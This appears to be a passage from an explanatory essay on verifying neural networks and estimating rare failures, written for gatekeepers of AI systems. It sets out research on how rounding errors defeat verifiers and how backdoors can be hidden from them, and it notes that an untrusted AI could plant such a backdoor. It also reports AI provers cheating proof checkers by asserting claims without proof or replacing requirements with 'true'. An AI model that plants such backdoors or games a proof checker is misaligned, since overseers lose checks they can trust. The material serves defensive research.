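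Both did better than sampling, and importance sampling did best. But before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true frequencies of other tokens. Someone who needs an estimate because the true frequency is unknown can't do this.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a score that needs no such adjustment, and the ranking changed. Importance sampling often returned 0 for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation never did, but its estimates were too high, especially for those tokens. It overestimates because it recombines uncorrelated parts at random, and uncorrelated parts need not be independent. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, but recombining them at random produces pairs that can't occur, such as x = 1 and x² = 0.

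Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-billion chance is nine successive one-in-ten chances. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, makes altered copies of them, and repeats this with a stricter threshold. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and a few were far too low, most visibly for hexadecimal strings. Parulekar and Liu attribute these low estimates to the distribution they assumed for the activations. When underestimates were penalised heavily, the older method scored better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is the better fault for a safety decision, but neither method guarantees the direction of its error. Even the "true" frequencies are rough for the rarest events, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times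 in 4.3 billion runs.

### Reading the answer off the weights

ARC's newest result, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), covers ordinary feed-forward networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Instead of sampling, the method tracks the distribution of activations from layer to layer using averages, variances, correlations and, for more accuracy, measures of departure from a normal distribution.

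Calculating a neuron's average output with a formula can take much less work than sampling. For example, if the input to a ReLU is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average by sampling, with a typical error of 0.001, takes about 340,000 samples.

In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method matched the accuracy of sampling with 10 to 100 times less arithmetic. With two hidden layers they needed about 1,000 times less, but with eight the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also tested rare events by estimating how often a neuron's input exceeds a high threshold, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples. The typical error was under 30 per cent for probabilities around one in 570,000. By my arithmetic, sampling would need about 6 million runs for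 the same accuracy.

So far, these savings are mostly theoretical. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), acknowledges that the programs often take longer than sampling in practice because nobody has optimised them. More importantly, the theorem bounds the average error over random weights, and trained weights are far from random. ARC says handling trained networks is essential for practical use and hopes to do it by updating an explanation of the network at every training step. *ARC's research agenda*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the work on random networks the agenda's one concrete result.

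Other researchers work with models closer to those in use. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question. The method samples from a version of the model made deliberately unsafe, then corrects for the difference between the two. In May 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, announced a way to predict rare failures of language models with 30 times fewer runs. If that reduction held for a failure rate of one in a billion, 100 million runs would replace 3 billion, but the result would be a prediction, not a confidence limit.

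An operator facing ordinary use could use such estimates to decide which failures to investigate first, but shouldn't treat them as a limit on the risk. They are even less reliable against an attacker. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible attack at least a small probability, and then estimating the chance of catastrophe under it. For texts of ten random tokens, ruling out every dangerous text means showing that this chance is below 10^−47, which amounts to a worst-case guarantee. The tests on language models went down only to 10^−9.

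## Does the proof cover the system that runs, and what does it cost?

The proofs described so far treat a network or a controller as a formula on real numbers. A computer stores each number with limited precision and rounds after almost every operation, so the program that runs computes a slightly different function from the one in the theorem. The difference is usually tiny, but it can make a proved statement false for the program.

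### Rounding errors

The 32-bit format that most machine-learning software uses by default keeps 24 binary digits. Above 2^24, or about 17 million, it has no odd numbers, so adding 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24 again. A computer therefore gets

2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 0, but 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 = 1.

Both sums equal 1 in the 64-bit format. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), some neural network chips use 16 or even 8 bits.

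Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to defeat a complete verifier called MIPVerify. They started with images for which the verifier had proved that no small change alters the label, and then did the following:

1. They darkened the image until the verifier could only just prove it stable.
2. They had the verifier find the worst image within the allowed distance. Its margin was almost zero.
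3. They changed the pixels of that image at random by up to 0.0000002, until rounding errors tipped the label.

They tried this with 32 handwritten digits and 32 colour photographs, running each through the same network in five ways in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the verifier had ruled out. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

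These images are contrived, and for most inputs rounding is harmless. The largest margin that the random changes overcame was 0.00032. CROWN, which gives looser bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original digits stable but none of the darkened ones, so its looseness happened to protect against rounding errors. That protection fails if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron that is always off in exact arithmetic but that rounding errors can switch on very slightly. Later layers can multiply its tiny output by 10 million, making it as large as an ordinary score. CROWN certified this network, but Jia and Rinard found counterexamples on all five implementations.

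Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and hid backdoors that depend on how a computer adds numbers. In the 32-bit format, one of their neurons adds 512 ones, then adds 2^24 and subtracts it again. In that order, the result is 512. If a GPU starts with 2^24 instead, every 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. The rest of the network gives correct labels when the result is 512 and wrong ones when it is 0. A verifier that follows the written order gets an interval that contains only 512, even if it rounds every bound outwards, so it misses the case where the result is 0.

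They tested ten set-ups of well-known verifiers, including three of β-CROWN, a component of the tool that wins the verification competition. All ten missed both this backdoor and another that reacts to the number format. The second cut a digit classifier's accuracy from 98.11 to 0.11 per cent when the network ran in the wrong format. The first never activated in the eight environments they tried, so it shows a gap in the proofs but not yet a working attack. An easier variant activated in one of the eight, and six of the ten set-ups missed it. All the verifiers caught another variant, which activated on a GPU when images arrived one at a time but not when they arrived in batches of ten.

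Nobody will train such a neuron by accident, so these attacks are a remote concern for a company that verifies its own image classifier. They matter much more for a gatekeeper deciding whether to approve a controller designed by an untrusted AI, because that AI could plant the backdoor.

### Remedies and their price

Jia and Rinard warn that a network can magnify rounding errors by any factor, so verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 guarantees nothing.

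A sounder method is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval contains both the exact result and the rounded one. Szász and colleagues prove that this works if the deployed network adds numbers in a fixed order and the verifier uses the same order and precision. The operator therefore has to give up hardware and software that reorder sums for speed, and has to verify again after changing the hardware or software.

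If the order is unknown, Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the most extreme result is NP-hard, and they expect verification without strong assumptions to be prohibitively expensive. This seems too pessimistic for ordinary sums, because a verifier only needs a bound. By a standard result of numerical analysis, adding n numbers in any order gives an error of at most about

n · 2^−24 · (the sum of their absolute values)

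in the 32-bit format. For a neuron that adds 784 terms with absolute values totalling 10, that is 0.0005. For the backdoor neuron it is over 1,000, so a verifier that used this bound would refuse to certify the network. The bound doesn't cover methods like Winograd convolution, which compute different sums altogether.

The Lipschitz constant also limits how much later layers can magnify the rounding errors of earlier ones. If rounding moves the first layer's output by 0.0005 and nine more layers each have a constant of 4, the proof has to allow for a change of about 130 in the scores. If each constant is 1, the errors add up but aren't magnified. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies this problem for Lipschitz certificates. But a constant of 1 also assumes exact real arithmetic. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt keeps its matrices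 orthogonal using reduced-precision arithmetic, so whether its constant is valid depends on the arithmetic used in training as well as in certification.

Computing with exact fractions would eliminate rounding, but both the verifier and the deployed network would have to use them, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that uses them.

Quantised networks avoid the problem by allowing only evenly spaced values. Suppose all weights and activations are multiples of 1/64. Every product of a weight and an activation is then a multiple of 1/4096, and so is every sum of these products. If the computer's error is below 0.0001, which is less than half that spacing, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result, whatever order the computer added the products in. But someone has to train a good network under this restriction, which researchers have studied much less than ordinary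 training.

Quantisation creates a new problem for controllers, a "dead zone" in which the controller can no longer steer, described in *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026), a set of slides that includes work with ARIA. In the example from the section on world models, a controller keeps a pole upright with a push of −3 times the tilt. If the motor can only push in steps of 0.1, the push rounds to 0 whenever the tilt is below about 0.017. The pole then tips until the tilt is large enough for the motor to push again, so it hovers near 0.017, although the proof for real numbers shows it returning to exactly 0. The remedy is to prove a weaker statement, that the certificate function falls everywhere outside a small region around the target.

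### A certifier that is itself proved correct

Ordinary bugs in the checking software can do more damage than rounding. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a program by Leino and colleagues that uses a Lipschitz bound to certify images, and found three ways to make it issue false certificates.

In the most striking example, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, a rescaling that leaves the network's function unchanged. The program estimated each layer's norm by repeated multiplication (the power method). After each step, it divided the vector by its length plus 0.000000001, a constant added to avoid dividing by zero. Once the weights were small enough, this constant distorted the estimate and made the bound on L far too low. The program then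 reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 per cent at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified. The program also certified, at any radius, every input for which all classes had the same score, although such an input lies exactly on a boundary.

The replacement is written in Dafny, whose software proves that the code meets its specification. Under that specification, if the program certifies an output for radius ε, no input within ε of the original gets a different label. The program first computes, once per network, a bound on how fast the difference between each pair of scores can change. This bound is the product of the norms of all layers but the last, multiplied by the length of the difference between the two relevant rows of the last matrix. Then, for each image, the program checks that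 the top score exceeds every other score by more than ε times the bound for that pair.

The power method approaches a norm from below, so Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. For a matrix M, it starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the norm being bounded. Replacing M by MᵀM squares the norm being bounded, so the square root of the new Frobenius norm is a tighter upper bound. For a matrix that stretches one coordinate by 3 and the other by 4, the true norm is 4 and the successive bounds are 5, 4.28 and 4.05.

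The program calculates with exact fractions, so its own rounding can't cause a false certificate. It cuts off long fractions to save time, but keeps track of the resulting error and adds it to the bound. These are the results on a laptop:

| Images | Hidden neurons | Radius | Time to bound L | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,024 | 0.3 | 17 min | 98.4% | 95.40% |
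| Fashion MNIST (clothes) | 1,664 | 0.25 | 20 min | 89.1% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 1,536 | 0.141 | 19 hours | 57.7% | 35.95% |

After that, each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network. Using the verified certifier instead of the unverified program lowers certified accuracy by at most 0.22 percentage points on the same networks. The CIFAR-10 figure is low mainly because the certifier can handle only simple networks, with ordinary layers, ReLU and no biases. LipNeXt certifies 81.7 per cent at about the same radius.

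The Dafny proof assumes three well-known theorems of linear algebra without proving them. Anyone who uses the certifier also has to trust Dafny, its compiler and the computer. The largest gap is that the specification describes the network in real numbers, but the network runs in floating point. Attacks that exploit rounding therefore still apply to the network, though not to the certifier.

### The price of a verified kernel

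Tobler and colleagues report that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. The usual example for comparison is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what all other software may do). In 2009, its developers finished proving that its roughly 10,000 lines of C code do what the specification requires.

Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools, and that repeating it would take less than 10. Lin's summary of the original paper gives 2.2 person-years for the C code and about 11 for the verification. The proof has about 200,000 lines, or at least 20 per line of code. About 80 per cent of the effort went into invariants, properties that every kernel operation must preserve. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, some hand-written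 machine code and the start-up code were correct.

The microkerneldude blog post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts the cost at under $400 per line, or about $3.5 million for the kernel, excluding one-off investments. A comparable kernel without a proof had cost between a half and a third as much. Trustworthy Systems cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional high-level security certification, which gives less assurance. So the proof was good value for a small program that much else depends on, but at that price nobody would verify the tens of millions of lines in an ordinary operating system.

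### How far AI has cut the price

The success rates that Tegmark reported in 2025 for writing code together with a proof come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which counted a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model for each language did considerably worse. The increase from 68 to 96 per cent in proving existing Dafny code compares one model with the combined results of several, and the best single model reached 89 per cent. The combined rate is still a fair measure of what is possible, since an operator can run nine models and keep whichever answer passes the proof checker, but doing so takes more computing.

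The tasks were small, typically under 100 lines of code. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes by hand and found that about 9 per cent had a specification that was too weak, and another 15 per cent had one that a model had translated badly from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the AI had proved something other than what people wanted.

*AlgoVeri* (2026) tested newer models on classical algorithms, with the same requirements in all three languages and a check that the solution followed the instructions. The success rates were much lower:

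| Test | Dafny | Rust | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, any of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| *AlgoVeri*, Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| *AlgoVeri*, GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

The drop comes from harder tasks and a stricter check, not worse models. These results appeared in February 2026, and stronger models have come out since. In Dafny, the additional check lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate by about 15 percentage points by rejecting solutions that had passed the verifier.

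Results on real software are better. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) uses proof tasks from verified systems written in Rust, such as a memory allocator, storage software and an operating system. Claude Opus 4.5 proved between 83 and 100 per cent of the tasks in each of eight projects, at an average cost of about $14 per task, while an older AI tool proved 20 per cent overall. People had already designed these systems to be verifiable and broken the proofs into pieces. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) counts 849 tasks in the whole collection, so trying them all at $14 each would cost about $12,000.

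The closest comparison with seL4 is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small teaching kernel. The project took 102 days, and the agents were active for 2,153 hours. They cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers. This excludes the time of the people who wrote 6,058 prompts, about 59 a day. Paying per token would also have cost more than the subscriptions. The agents read 174 billion tokens, which would cost over $17,000 at only ten cents per million. Even so, a few months of work is a small fraction of the 11 person-years for seL4. The two kernels differ, and the xv6 project could use tools that didn't exist in 2009, so the ratio doesn't measure the contribution of AI alone.

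In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), one expert directed AI agents that moved a verified C compiler from one proof language to another in about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction. The agents had the original proofs to work from, which makes the task much easier than proving a new compiler correct.

Proof engineering with AI can still be slow. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), which tests AI on the seL4 proofs, mentions that a single step in one of them can take more than a minute to process. Trying a thousand versions of that step one after another would take most of a day.

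*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust. Bursuc and colleagues had to block several tricks, such as a command that tells the checker to accept a claim without proof, or a change that replaces the requirement with "true". A gatekeeper needs the same defences, and a person still has to read the specification.

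### Where cheaper proofs help

Gatekeepers stand to gain most from AI provers because they are small programs. One that compares a DNA sequence with an approved list, or that decides when a backup controller should take over, is far smaller than a kernel. AI provers could also extend the certifier by Tobler and colleagues to networks with biases and convolutions, and prove the three facts it leaves unproved. Such work is mainly writing long arguments whose outline people already know.

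Faster search also helps when a certificate exists but is hard to find. For the small network in the section on Lipschitz bounds, the multipliers 2 and 3 reduce the proof to one line of algebra that is easy to check. An AI might guess an energy-like quantity that can be used to prove a machine stays within its limits. But checking the certificate can be the slow part. For the pole on a cart, the verifier needed 21 hours after training had produced the certificate. A better search would shorten that time only if it found a certificate that is easier to check.

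No prover can establish a false bound, such as a Lipschitz constant below 10 for a controller whose true constant is 1,000. Nor does a proof make a vacuous bound useful. An AI could prove that the best transformer by Newhouse and colleagues has a constant below 10^264, but a bound that large is useless as a safety guarantee. If the transformer's true constant is 100, a proof of a much tighter bound may exist and an AI might find it, but if the true constant is 10^100, a useful bound would require a different network.

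Faster proof search doesn't remove worst-case hardness. One counterexample proves that a network violates its specification, but nobody knows a kind of proof that is always short when there is no counterexample, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If they are right, some safe networks have no proof short enough to write down, so even an AI that always found the shortest proof would fail on them. People can avoid many of these cases by training networks to be easy to verify, as Soletskyi and Dalrymple did, but then the gain comes from the training rather than from faster search.

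Some quantities in a proof, such as how hard a car brakes on a wet road, are facts about the world that engineers have to measure.

The specification may also leave out something that people need. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an AI system that produced verified solutions for 52 of 100 programming problems of medium difficulty. When the researchers translated the programs into Python and ran the usual tests, only 6 passed. Of the others, 44 took too long and 2 used too much memory. None failed for giving a wrong answer, which is what the proofs covered, but the specifications didn't limit time or memory. Some of the failures were due to Python being slow. The tests revealed the missing requirements only because the people who wrote the tests had already thought of setting limits.
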